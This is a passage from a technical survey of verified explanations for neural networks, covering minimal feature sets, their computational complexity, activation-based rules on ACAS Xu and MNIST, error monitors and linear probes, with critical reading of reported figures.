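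for every x: if ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S, then N(x) = N(v).

Izza and Marques-Silva call a minimal set of this kind a distance-restricted abductive explanation. It answers the question why the network gave this answer. A contrastive explanation answers the opposite question, why it did not give another one, and consists of a minimal set of features whose change can alter the answer. For the input (1, −1) to the four-neuron network, both depend heavily on the radius:

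| Radius | Minimal sets that fix the answer | Minimal sets whose change can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | The empty set | None |
| From 1 to below 1.43 | x1 alone, or x2 alone | x1 and x2 together |
| From 1.43 to below 2 | x2 alone | x2 alone |
| 2 or more | x1 and x2 together | x1 alone, or x2 alone |

Below the robust radius, no change to the input can alter the network's answer, so no part of the input needs to be held fixed and the explanation is empty. At large radii, the explanation is the whole input. Only radii in between can give an informative explanation, and the choice of radius largely determines what that explanation is.

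The standard way to find a minimal set is the deletion algorithm. It begins with all features fixed at their present values. It then frees one feature and uses the verifier to check whether the network gives a different answer for any input in the enlarged region. If the verifier proves that there is no such input, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again. The algorithm repeats this for every feature, so an MNIST image takes 784 checks. One pass is enough because freeing more features only enlarges the region, so a feature that had to be fixed again can't become free later.

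The explanation depends on which input is tried first. At radius 1.2 in the table, trying x1 first leaves x2, and trying x2 first leaves x1. Both explanations are correct, so calling either one "the reason" for the answer is misleading. In practice, programs try the least sensitive pixels first because this usually leaves a smaller set.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the deletion algorithm with abstraction and refinement. The program first makes a smaller network by replacing most of the neurons in each hidden layer with the range of values they can take in the region. The smaller network outputs a range for each class that contains the original network's score. If the lowest score for the right class is above the highest score for every other class, the original network also picks the right class throughout the region.

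If the ranges overlap, the program runs a suspected counterexample through the original network. If the class changes, the feature has to stay fixed. If it doesn't, the overlap came from the simplification, and the program restores some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 percent of the neurons and adds 10 percentage points at each step.

A small example in the paper has three inputs and two classes, and simplifies the merging for clarity. The input (0, 1, 1) scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. With only the third input fixed, merging all three hidden neurons gives score ranges of 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2, which overlap. Merging only two of them gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, so the third input alone guarantees class 2.

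Bassan and colleagues measured the average time per image. In a separate test with a time limit, they counted the pixels still in the explanation when time ran out. The limits were 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

| Data set | Radius | Time, deletion alone | Time, with abstraction | Pixels left, deletion alone | Pixels left, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
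| MNIST | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

The explanations are smaller because of the time limit. With the same feature order and enough time, both methods reach the same set. The proof that this set is minimal assumes that the verifier eventually resolves every query about the full network, which verifiers often fail to do.

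Even the smaller sets are large for such tiny radii. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness steps in an 8-bit image, which few people would notice. To guarantee the answer against such faint changes, the explanation still fixes about a quarter of the pixels in an MNIST image. For CIFAR-10, Bassan and colleagues chose a radius of a quarter of one brightness step because the network was not very robust. The guarantee is sound, but no other 8-bit image lies within that radius.

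*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses larger radii and a much larger network, with about 230,000 ReLUs. The network's developers had trained it on MNIST to withstand changes of up to 0.2, and the paper uses a radius of 0.25. For the first three test images, standard explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average and took about four hours each. The verifier found no counterexamples. Every pixel in these explanations was there because the verifier ran out of time on it, so nobody knows whether any of them matters.

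De Palma and colleagues address this by sorting the pixels into three groups: those the verifier proved irrelevant, those with a counterexample, and those it could not decide. Undecided pixels can still vary in later checks, which enlarges the search region and makes counterexamples easier to find. With this change, the average explanation had 457 pixels, 207 with a counterexample and 249 undecided, and the time fell to 74 minutes. In one of their pictures, the pixels with counterexamples show how the digit could turn into another. They find this highly interpretable, although they did not test it on other people. A counterexample for one pixel may also require changes to the undecided ones, so it does not show that the pixel is decisive by itself.

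### The cost of finding the smallest explanation

A minimal set is one from which no feature can be dropped, but a different set may be much smaller. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates the difference on a network that processes each feature separately and adds up the results. The deletion algorithm finds a minimal set by checking each feature once. Finding the smallest set is far harder because there can be many candidates. For example, if a classifier takes a majority vote among 11 yes-or-no features and all 11 are "yes", any six of them guarantee the result, and there are 462 ways to choose six.

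Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compared this task with its global counterpart, which is to find the smallest set of features whose values determine the answer for every possible input. They mostly considered yes-or-no features, but many of their results also apply to real-valued ones.

| Model | Smallest set for one input | Smallest set for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
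| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Proving that a region contains no counterexample is coNP-complete. The class Σ₂ᴾ is one level higher, because the solver has to search through exponentially many sets and solve a coNP-complete problem to check each one.

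Explaining a neural network's outputs on all inputs is easier than explaining one output, because the global problem has only one minimal solution. If feature sets S and T each determine every output, then changing a feature outside S never changes the output, and neither does changing one outside T. The features that S and T share are therefore sufficient. The deletion algorithm finds this unique minimal set whatever order it tries the features in, with one verifier call per feature.

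Bassan, Amir and Katz also prove that the global set contains exactly those features that can change the answer on their own for at least one input. For an image classifier, with all conceivable images as inputs, that is probably nearly every pixel. The global explanation takes less computation to find and applies to every input, but a list of nearly all the pixels explains nothing. A useful global description needs something other than a list of input features.

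Explanations can take less computation to find when the network has a simpler structure. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies additive networks with added terms for groups of interacting features. Finding the smallest explanation remains Σ₂ᴾ-hard even if each group has a small fixed size, but a suitable arrangement of the groups reduces the number of verifier calls from exponential to linear. Each call still has to succeed, and according to the paper, verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

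### Regions read from the network's own neurons

Feature sets fix some coordinates and keep the others within a chosen radius. An input property needs no fixed coordinates or chosen radius, because the network's neurons determine its shape. Gopinath and colleagues describe input properties as similar to anchors, except that they come from analysing the network's internals and have a formal guarantee.

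An activation pattern is closed if, for each neuron it contains, it also contains every neuron that feeds into that neuron, directly or through other layers. A closed pattern always defines a convex region, which can be proved layer by layer.

- A neuron in the first layer receives w·x + β, a linear function of the input x plus a constant. Requiring the neuron to be on means w·x + β > 0, and requiring it to be off means w·x + β ≤ 0. In both cases the allowed inputs form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.
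- For a neuron in a later layer, suppose that each neuron feeding into it either is off and outputs zero, or is on and outputs a linear function of x. The later neuron receives a weighted sum of these outputs plus its bias, which is again a linear function of x. Its required state therefore adds one more half-space. If the neuron is on, it outputs this linear function, so the same argument works for the next layer.

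The region is the overlap of all these half-spaces. Each half-space contains the straight line between any two of its points, so their overlap does too, which means the region is convex.

The proof fails for patterns that are not closed. In the four-neuron network, the pattern "c off" does not specify the states of a and b, which feed into c. Both (−1, −1) and (7, 3) satisfy the pattern, but at their midpoint (3, 1) neuron c receives 0.2 and is on, so the region is not convex. If we also require a and b to be on, the condition on c becomes the single inequality 0.3x1 ≤ 0.7x2, and the region is convex.

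Gopinath and colleagues find input properties by greedy relaxation. They start with the activation signature of one input, which is closed because it includes every neuron, and remove requirements as long as the verifier can still prove the output condition.

1. Check whether the full signature guarantees the answer. If it does not, because a class boundary crosses the linear region, add the output condition itself. The network is linear there, so this adds only linear inequalities, and the search ends.
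2. Free all neurons in the last hidden layer, then all those in the layer before it, and so on, until the guarantee fails. Restore the layer at which it failed.
3. Free the neurons in that layer one at a time, and restore each one that turns out to be necessary.

For (1, −1), the signature is a on, b off, c on and d off. The explanation still holds when c and d are freed, but freeing the first layer as well leaves no condition. Both a and b are necessary, so the result is the 90-degree wedge with a on and b off. The procedure needs at most n + m verifier calls, where n is the number of layers and m is the largest number of neurons in a layer, whereas trying every pattern would take exponentially many. The result is minimal in the same sense as with the deletion algorithm: no smaller closed pattern inside it would suffice, but another pattern might still cover more inputs.

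#### Flight states in ACAS Xu

A convex region with hundreds of sides in 784 dimensions is not something a person can picture. Gopinath and colleagues had more success with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft from a family developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. One implementation uses 45 neural networks. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network applies, and that network then takes five inputs:

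- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading, in radians, with positive angles to the left
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the speed of the drone, in feet per second
- the speed of the intruder

The network that Gopinath and colleagues studied scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right) and selects the one with the lowest score. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so greedy relaxation needs roughly 56 verifier calls.

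To make the regions readable, Gopinath and colleagues fitted a box inside each one, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. In the wedge from the toy network, for example, every point of a box satisfies x1 > x2 if the box's lower limit for x1 is greater than its upper limit for x2. Each inequality of a region becomes a condition on the limits in this way, and a linear programming solver finds the box with the largest total width. Gopinath and colleagues give two boxes as examples, and engineers who knew the system confirmed that several of the resulting statements were valid.

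| Input | Clear of conflict | Strong left |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 31,900 to 37,976 | 499 |
| Direction of intruder | 1.684 to 2.5133 | −3.14 to −0.314 |
| Relative heading | −2.83 | −3.14 to 0 |
| Speed of drone | 414.3 to 506.86 | 100 to 571 |
| Speed of intruder | 300 | 0 to 150 |

Both explanations make sense to a non-expert and are much closer to reasons than a set of 204 pixels is. In the first, the intruder is six to seven miles away, to the left and slightly or well behind, and flies in nearly the opposite direction. In the second, a slow intruder is very close on the right, and the drone should turn sharply left, away from it.

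The engineers also confirmed a statement found by fixing as few inputs as possible. If the intruder is 48,608 feet directly behind the drone with a relative heading of −2.83, the advice is "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. It is plausible that speed doesn't matter here, because the aircraft are flying apart.

The engineers' confirmation is evidence that the boxes are meaningful, but not that they are sufficient to guarantee the network's output. Some of the boxes came from patterns that the verifier could not prove within 12 hours, and Gopinath and colleagues do not state whether the two examples are among them. Both examples also have zero volume in the five-dimensional input space, because the first applies only if the intruder flies at exactly 300 feet per second and the second only at a distance of exactly 499 feet. This is partly due to the method, which limits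 each box to the range of values found among the data points that satisfy the pattern. If all of those points have the same speed, the box includes only that speed.

#### How few inputs a region covers

Gopinath and colleagues remark that input properties may be easy to interpret but often have "tiny support". A region built from the full signature of one input may contain only that input and a few others very close to it. On the ACAS Xu network, for example, they proved 3,600 input properties for the advice "clear of conflict", which came from 5,532 data points, or about 1.5 points per property.

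They also list 22 input properties for an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. The largest covers 3,904 images classified as 6 and constrains only the first layer and part of the second. Eleven of the 22 cover 19 images or fewer. A property that stops at an early layer can still cover few images. One for the digit 1 constrains the first layer and six neurons of the second, but covers only two images.

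The box fitted to a 1 that the network misread as a 2 supplied many more images with the same error, which developers could use for retraining. But the images in a box mostly look like the one it came from, so a 7 in another person's handwriting will usually need its own property. The property that constrains all ten layers covers only one image, presumably the one it was derived from.

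## Rules read from one hidden layer

Input properties cover so few images partly because they also fix all the earlier neurons that feed into them. A layer property constrains only one hidden layer and leaves all earlier neurons free.

Write h(x) for the list of outputs of the layer's neurons on input x. A layer property is a set of conditions σ on some of these outputs such that

for every x: if h(x) satisfies σ, then the network's output satisfies P,

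where P is an output condition such as "the answer is 7". In the 2019 version by Gopinath and colleagues, each condition requires one neuron to be on or off. We can picture h(x) as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Each condition limits the point's position along one axis, so the allowed points form a box, which may extend to infinity in some directions. A box is convex, so the region is convex in the layer's own space.

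The region that a layer property covers in the input space is generally not convex. Suppose k neurons feed into the ones that σ constrains. They have 2^k possible combinations of states, and adding any one combination to σ gives a closed pattern, whose region is convex. The layer property covers the union of these regions. In the four-neuron network, "c on, d off" splits into four pieces, two of which are empty. In the ACAS Xu network, 200 neurons come before the fifth layer, so a property at that layer could have up to 2^200 pieces (about 10^60), though most combinations presumably never occur. Because the union need not be convex, a layer property can cover two 7s even if their pixel-by-pixel average is a blur that the network classifies as something else.

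### Mining rules with a decision tree

Trying every possible pattern is out of the question, so Gopinath and colleagues learn layer properties from data.

1. Run a large set of inputs through the network. For each one, record the states of the layer's neurons and the network's answer.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the answer from the states. The tree asks about one neuron at a time and picks the question that best separates the answers.
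3. Read each path from the root of the tree to a leaf as a rule, and discard impure paths, which contain inputs with different answers.
4. Rank the remaining rules by support, the number of inputs that satisfy them.
5. Test the best rules on new data, or ask a verifier to prove them.

Learning the rules took about 45 seconds per layer on the ACAS Xu network. Proving a rule takes one verifier call if the first attempt succeeds, while finding one input property takes roughly 56 calls.

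Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the method with five inputs to the four-neuron network:

| Input | a | b | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

Their tree gives the rule "a on, b off", which describes the 90-degree wedge. They discard the path "a on, b on" because it is impure, containing both (1, 0) and (4, 3).

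The same five inputs could also have produced a false rule. Both inputs with b off are in class 1, so a tree that splits on b first stops there and produces the rule "if b is off, the class is 1". This tree even scores better on the usual measures of how well a split separates the classes. The rule fits all five inputs, but it is false in general because it also covers (−1, 0), where the two outputs tie.

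A verifier would find the counterexample, and the 2019 method would then repair the rule by adding a condition for each neuron in the layer that has the same state for all supporting inputs. Here neuron a is on for both supporting inputs, so the repair restores the correct wedge. If the proof fails again, the method fixes every neuron in the layer to its state for one supporting input. If that also fails, the method discards the rule.

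### Coverage on ACAS Xu and MNIST

For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues mined rules from 384,221 inputs. The broadest rule uses layer 5 and predicts "clear of conflict". According to the text, it has 109,417 supporting inputs, or about 28 percent of the data. Their table lists 109,147, which is probably a slip.

| Layer | Rules for "clear of conflict" | Largest support | Largest support for "weak left" |
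|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 32,384 | 265 |
| 2 | 1,924 | 51,709 | 497 |
| 3 | 3,923 | 26,134 | 210 |
| 4 | 1,554 | 25,489 | 732 |
| 5 | 834 | 109,147 | 120 |

Support does not grow steadily with depth. Layer 2 has a broader rule for "clear of conflict" than layer 3 or 4, and for the much rarer advice "weak left", layer 5 has the narrowest best rule of any layer. The layer 5 figures also need some caution, because its 834 rules have a combined support of 2.2 million, almost six times the number of inputs. The leaves of one tree cannot overlap, so either these rules come from several trees or the total is wrong.

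Gopinath and colleagues proved the 3,600 input properties for this network by breaking down the layer-5 rule. They took inputs that satisfy the rule, recorded the states of all neurons up to layer 5, and proved a separate property for each distinct combination of states. Together these properties account for only about 5 percent of the rule's support. The proofs took one minute each on average, or 60 hours in total if run one after another, while the proof for the layer rule took less than five minutes.

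However, the verifier proved the tree's rule only after Gopinath and colleagues strengthened it to constrain 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, and they do not report how many inputs satisfy the stronger version. If the added conditions are ones that all 109,417 supporting inputs share, the stronger rule still covers those inputs and excludes only inputs outside the data. But they mention two rounds of strengthening, and the second can exclude most of the supporting inputs. The 28 percent is therefore the coverage of the unproved rule, and the proved rule could cover any share up to that.

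On the small MNIST network with ten neurons in each layer, one rule, or layer property, constrains six neurons of layer 7 and covers 5,145 images classified as 6. To see what such rules group together, Gopinath and colleagues chose five supporting images at random, broke the rule down into an input property for each image, and fitted a box to each property. Images drawn from the same box look alike, but the five boxes together show the same digit written in different ways. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that layer properties can "potentially capture common features across inputs".

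This improves coverage, but it is weak evidence that the images share a feature. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so the rule for 6 covers most of the 6s. Any condition that covers that many will include many people's handwriting, whether or not the images have anything in common except being a 6. The same list also gives a support of 19,962 for a rule for 0 and 18,735 for a rule for 1, roughly three times the number of such digits in the training set. These cannot be counts of distinct training images unless the network misclassifies thousands of other digits as 0 or 1.

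### Stopping the computation early

If a condition on an early layer determines the network's answer, a program can return that answer without computing the remaining layers. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a larger MNIST classifier with eight hidden layers. They mined rules at the first pooling layer, which has 4,608 neurons, and kept those with an accuracy above 98 percent on 5,000 validation images. When a new image satisfied one of these rules, the program returned the rule's answer; otherwise it ran the rest of the network.

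This saved 22 percent of the inference time but lowered accuracy from 0.9943 to 0.9903. The error rate therefore rose from 0.57 to 0.97 percent, an increase of 70 percent. Rules from the second pooling layer reduced accuracy less but also saved less time, because fewer layers remained to skip.

With proved rules, the program would always give the same answer as the full network, so it would lose no accuracy. Gopinath and colleagues relied on validation data instead because proofs take a lot of computation and their verifier, Reluplex, did not support this type of network. They also point out that a rule such as "this pattern means 7" may have exceptions in the original network but has none in the shortened program, which returns 7 whenever the pattern occurs. The rule is now true because the classifier has changed, but the image may still show a different digit.

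### What "proved" means in Prophecy

Prophecy, the 2025 software by Gopinath and colleagues, automates the whole procedure. A rule with thresholds, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6", still defines a box in the layer's space. The developers demonstrate Prophecy on an MNIST classifier whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. The table below gives three of the mined rules, all without exceptions in the training data. Recall is the share of the target group that satisfies the rule.

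| Target group | Layer the rule reads | Support in training | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s classified correctly | 32 neurons, on or off | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| 5s classified correctly | 10 neurons, thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| Misclassified images | 32 neurons, thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% |

The rule for 5 comes from a layer with exactly one neuron per digit, which almost certainly holds the class scores. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other score except the one for 9 to be at most 1,778.3. These bounds guarantee that 5 outscores every digit except possibly 9, so the rule restates the prediction with a safety margin. The rule for 2 looks far worse, covering less than a fifth of the 2s in the test set, but it comes from a layer that is actually hidden.

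To prove a rule, Prophecy makes up to three attempts with the verifier Marabou:

1. It takes all training images that satisfy the rule and finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel and of each neuron in the layer. For each competing class, Marabou then searches for an input within all these ranges that gives the competitor a higher score.
2. If Marabou finds such an input or runs out of time, Prophecy fixes every neuron in the layer at its value for one supporting image. The pixels may still vary within their ranges.
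3. If this fails too, Prophecy also fixes every pixel at its value for that image, which leaves a single input.

The third attempt always succeeds because the network's answer for that image is already known. The second attempt establishes little more than that, because the layer's values determine the network's answer, so all inputs with identical values there must get the same answer. Only a success on the first attempt shows more than a single run of the network would.

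Even the first attempt covers less than the rule itself. A rule's region in the layer's space is a box, and the tighter box around the supporting data lies inside it. The proof does not apply to a new image that satisfies the rule but has a pixel or neuron value outside the range seen in training. "Proved" can refer to a region that contains thousands of training images or to one image, so a reader needs to know which attempt succeeded.

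Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds on the first attempt, which is unsurprising for a rule about the scores themselves. For the rule for 2, the first attempt ruled out the digits 4 to 9, but Marabou ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. The partial result still guarantees that no input within the ranges will be classified as, for example, a 7.

### From training data to new inputs

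Most rules are never proved, so their value depends on how well they hold on new data. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tested this for a variant of the method that mines rules for features people can name, such as a circle in a digit or a pedestrian in a road scene. They could not obtain the original study's runway network, which Boeing owns, or its retrained driving network, so they wrote their own implementation and ran it on MNIST and on microscope images of three types of lymphoma. For each feature, they kept the rule with the largest support among those that had no exceptions in the training data.

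| Network | Average test precision | Average test recall |
|---|---|---|
| Runway images (original study) | 76.65% | 61.88% |
| Road scenes (original study) | 74.25% | 32.13% |
| MNIST, first network | 99.63% | 60.30% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 99.55% | 82.26% |
| Lymphoma, first network | 99.37% | 46.08% |
| Lymphoma, second network | 99.64% | 83.98% |

Precision was close to perfect on both new data sets and hardly depended on the network, but recall varied widely. Even when Formica and colleagues retrained the second lymphoma network on different portions of the same data, its average recall ranged from 67 to 90 percent. The share of a class that one rule covers therefore depends considerably on which network the training produces.

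The high precision partly reflects easy targets. For six of the ten digits, the best rule on the first MNIST network begins with a threshold on what appears to be the digit's own class score. The named features are also groups of labels. "Line" means any 1, 4 or 7, and "circle" means any 0, 6, 8 or 9, whatever the image looks like. Formica and colleagues also mined rules for all 375 combinations of two, three or four digits on LeNet-5. The rule for "1 or 6" had a recall of 94 percent, while the one for "circle" reached only 71 percent. A 1 and a 6 have no obvious shape in common, so high recall does not show that a rule detects a visual feature. The rules are also long, with an average of 23 conditions on the first MNIST network and 52 for "circle". Formica and colleagues consider this compact enough for engineers to interpret, but they did not test this with engineers.

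The original study's lower precision probably has to do with the amount of data. One of its runway rules had only five supporting images and a test precision of zero. If a rule fails for a share p of inputs, the probability that it holds for n random inputs in a row is (1 − p)^n. With n = 5, this probability is still 5 percent when p is 45 percent, so five successes barely limit the failure rate. With n = 4,332, it is 5 percent when p is only about 0.07 percent. This calculation assumes that the rule was not selected for having no failures on those inputs. Decision trees select rules that way, so the true failure rate can be much higher, especially if the tree can split on many neurons.

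The 2025 experiment with CLIP is an extreme case. CLIP is a vision-language model that classifies an image by choosing the caption that matches it best. Gopinath and colleagues gave it 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks, and it classified about 98 percent correctly. They then mined rules for when CLIP is right and when it is wrong from 497 images, 400 classified correctly and 97 misclassified. The layer they read produces 263,168 numbers per image.

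In training, the best rule for correct answers had no exceptions and covered 92 percent of them. In the test, its precision was 67 percent and its recall 69 percent. For errors, the best rule covered 44 percent in training, again without exceptions, but only 8 percent in the test, with a precision of 36 percent. These percentages imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 misclassified images, so we can work out how many of each satisfied the rules:

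| Rule | Correctly classified test images | Misclassified test images |
|---|---|---|
| "CLIP is right" | 69 of 100 | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| "CLIP is wrong" | 7 of 100 | 4 of 49 (8%) |

Each rule applies to correct and misclassified images at practically the same rate. The precision of 67 percent matches the share of test images that the model classified correctly. On new images, these rules contain no detectable information about errors, although Gopinath and colleagues see "potential in capturing the logic" behind the model's behaviour. With 348 training images and more than a quarter of a million neurons to choose from, a tree can find a clean separation by chance. A second version with separate rules for cars and trucks caught one of 21 misclassified cars and three of 28 misclassified trucks. The experiment does show that the software can process a model of this size, since extracting the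 rules took only 81 seconds.

### Monitoring a network in use

A monitor reads a network's hidden activations while it runs and raises an alarm when a rule on those activations predicts a wrong answer. No verifier can prove such a rule. Marabou can prove that a network answers 2 throughout a region, but it cannot prove that 2 is right, because the network does not contain the correct answers. Gopinath and colleagues faced this problem with a network that estimates the noise of an aircraft wing section. They mined rules for estimates within 0.192 of the true value. They did not know the true value for unseen inputs, so they set out to prove only that the estimate stays within the range of the training outputs, plus or minus 0.192, a condition that a badly wrong estimate can also meet.

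Monitors therefore have to be tested on data. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared three of them, and two of Prophecy's developers took part. Prophecy mines rules for correct and incorrect answers at several layers and takes a majority vote. SelfChecker estimates how each class's activations are distributed at each layer, and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers indicate a different class from the network's answer. DeepInfer works backwards from the output to derive conditions that inputs should meet, and counts how many of them a new input violates.

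The three monitors ran on a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 80 percent accuracy. The table's last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if alarms and errors coincide perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms on correct answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 91 of 1,860 (5%) | 2% | 0.06 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 1,511 of 2,043 (74%) | 18% | 0.50 |
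| SelfChecker | 1,251 of 1,955 (64%) | 3% | 0.68 |
| DeepInfer | 3,938 of 4,401 (89%) | 27% | 0.63 |

Prophecy's first result is close to useless. Pinconschi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier making few mistakes on the training data, which left the tree few errors to learn from. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Prophecy caught most errors, but about half of its alarms were false. SelfChecker caught somewhat fewer errors with far fewer false alarms. Its result shows that the hidden layers contained a good deal of information about errors, and that the tree's rules missed most of it.

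DeepInfer's result is hard to interpret because the error counts are inconsistent. The classifier made 1,955 errors on 10,000 test images according to the description of the networks, but DeepInfer's row implies 4,401. Prophecy's two rows are also inconsistent with each other and with that description. On 29 small networks for tabular data such as credit applications, the average correlations were 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy, but some of those rows have similar discrepancies, so the ranking is uncertain. Pinconschi and colleagues report great difficulty reproducing DeepInfer's published results. Prophecy was the only one of the three that ran on both images and tables without changes.

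In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues cut the time per prediction of Prophecy's monitor by about 70 percent on average by storing the tree itself instead of a list of rules, but this did not improve its accuracy. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) trained a small network to predict a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors from how its activations change between layers. The monitor was measured by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random error a higher alarm score than a random correct answer. Guessing would score 50 percent, and three runs that differed only in the random seed scored 50.0, 90.9 and 96.2 percent. The frequency analysis that gives the method its name may not help, since the score rose from 90.9 to 95.8 percent without it. A monitor that does no better than guessing in one of three training runs is not ready for use,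 although testing could reveal the failure.

### Scores instead of rules

Linear probing uses the same activations to compute a score rather than to find a sufficient condition. A linear probe gives each neuron in a layer a weight and adds up the weighted activations to get the score. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced such probes to predict image classes from the hidden layers of image classifiers, and later researchers used them to predict whether a statement given to a language model is true.

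Tree rules and probes with a threshold are geometrically similar, since both define convex regions in the layer's space. A tree rule defines a box with sides parallel to the axes, so it depends on a few individual neurons. A probe with a threshold defines a half-space whose boundary can tilt in any direction, so it can combine weak signals from thousands of neurons. A verifier could in principle check whether a probe's half-space is sufficient for some output, just as it checks a rule, but researchers who use probes usually care about how well the score ranks new inputs and accept exceptions from the start. Gopinath and colleagues (2025) describe Prophecy as close to probing, but say that restricting each rule to one output condition and to the inputs that satisfy it makes the rules simple and precise.

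Probes have the better record so far at predicting errors. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a language model's answer would be right, based on its activations after the question but before the first word of the answer. For a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a prediction from the words of the question alone. They then used the probes to send each question to the cheapest model likely to solve it, which on one set of mathematics problems matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70 percent lower cost. Choosing a model this way doesn't require a sufficient condition, because an occasional wrong prediction only slightly reduces accuracy or wastes a little money.

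These probes ran the same risk of picking up chance patterns as the CLIP rules. Lugoloobi and colleagues penalised large weights and chose the layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a probe on data held back from its training. They also had thousands of questions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using probes instead of rules, and nobody seems to have run both on the same model and data.

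Linear probes can become less accurate as a model reasons for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, although the model's share of correct answers rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent. A small non-linear network reached 0.76 on the same activations, so they still held much of the information, but no longer along a single direction. Probes also transfer unevenly to new kinds of question. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues found that probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Lugoloobi and colleagues note that the same approach did much worse on school mathematics, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.693 for a direction computed from only fifty question-and-answer examples, which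 is well above guessing but would miss many errors.

*Probing and Steering* cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained to recognise true statements failed on simple negations. A probe may therefore have learned some other property that correlated with truth in its training data. A mined rule can have the same flaw, and a proof would not reveal it, because a verifier checks whether the rule is sufficient for the network's output, not what the rule means.

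## Activation patterns shared by a whole class

The decision tree that mines layer rules may split one class among many rules. In 2022, Geng and colleagues proposed starting from the class instead. They observed that images of the same digit put many of a network's hidden neurons into the same state, even when their pixels differ greatly. These shared states make up the class activation pattern, which they call a neural activation pattern (NAP). Unlike a rule read from one layer, it usually includes neurons from several hidden layers.

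A verifier needs a precise statement of what the network should do, but nobody can define a 7 in terms of pixels. Geng and colleagues point out that writing such a definition would be no easier than programming a digit classifier by hand, which training a network avoids. They therefore take the definition from the trained network. This makes it precise enough for a verifier, but it also means that the network's answers are checked against a standard taken from the network itself.

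### Counting which neurons agree

Mining a pattern takes one pass through the training images of a class. The program counts how often each neuron is on and compares the share with a threshold δ between 0.5 and 1:

- If the neuron is on for at least a share δ of the images, the pattern requires it to be on.
- If the neuron is on for at most a share 1 − δ, the pattern requires it to be off.
- Otherwise the pattern leaves the neuron free.

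The 2022 paper illustrates this with a network of six neurons that separates ten red points from ten green ones. The red points have three different activation signatures:

| Red points | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off | on | on |
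| Share on | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

At δ = 1, the pattern fixes neurons 2 to 5 and leaves neurons 1 and 6 free, so all ten points follow it. At δ = 0.9, it also requires neuron 6 to be off, and nine points follow it. At δ = 0.8, it requires neuron 1 to be on as well, and only seven do. (The paper prints the red pattern with the states of neurons 4 and 5 reversed, which contradicts its own counts.)

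Geng and colleagues call δ a relaxing factor. A lower δ relaxes the condition for including a neuron, but it makes the pattern itself stricter, because the pattern then includes more neurons and covers a smaller region.

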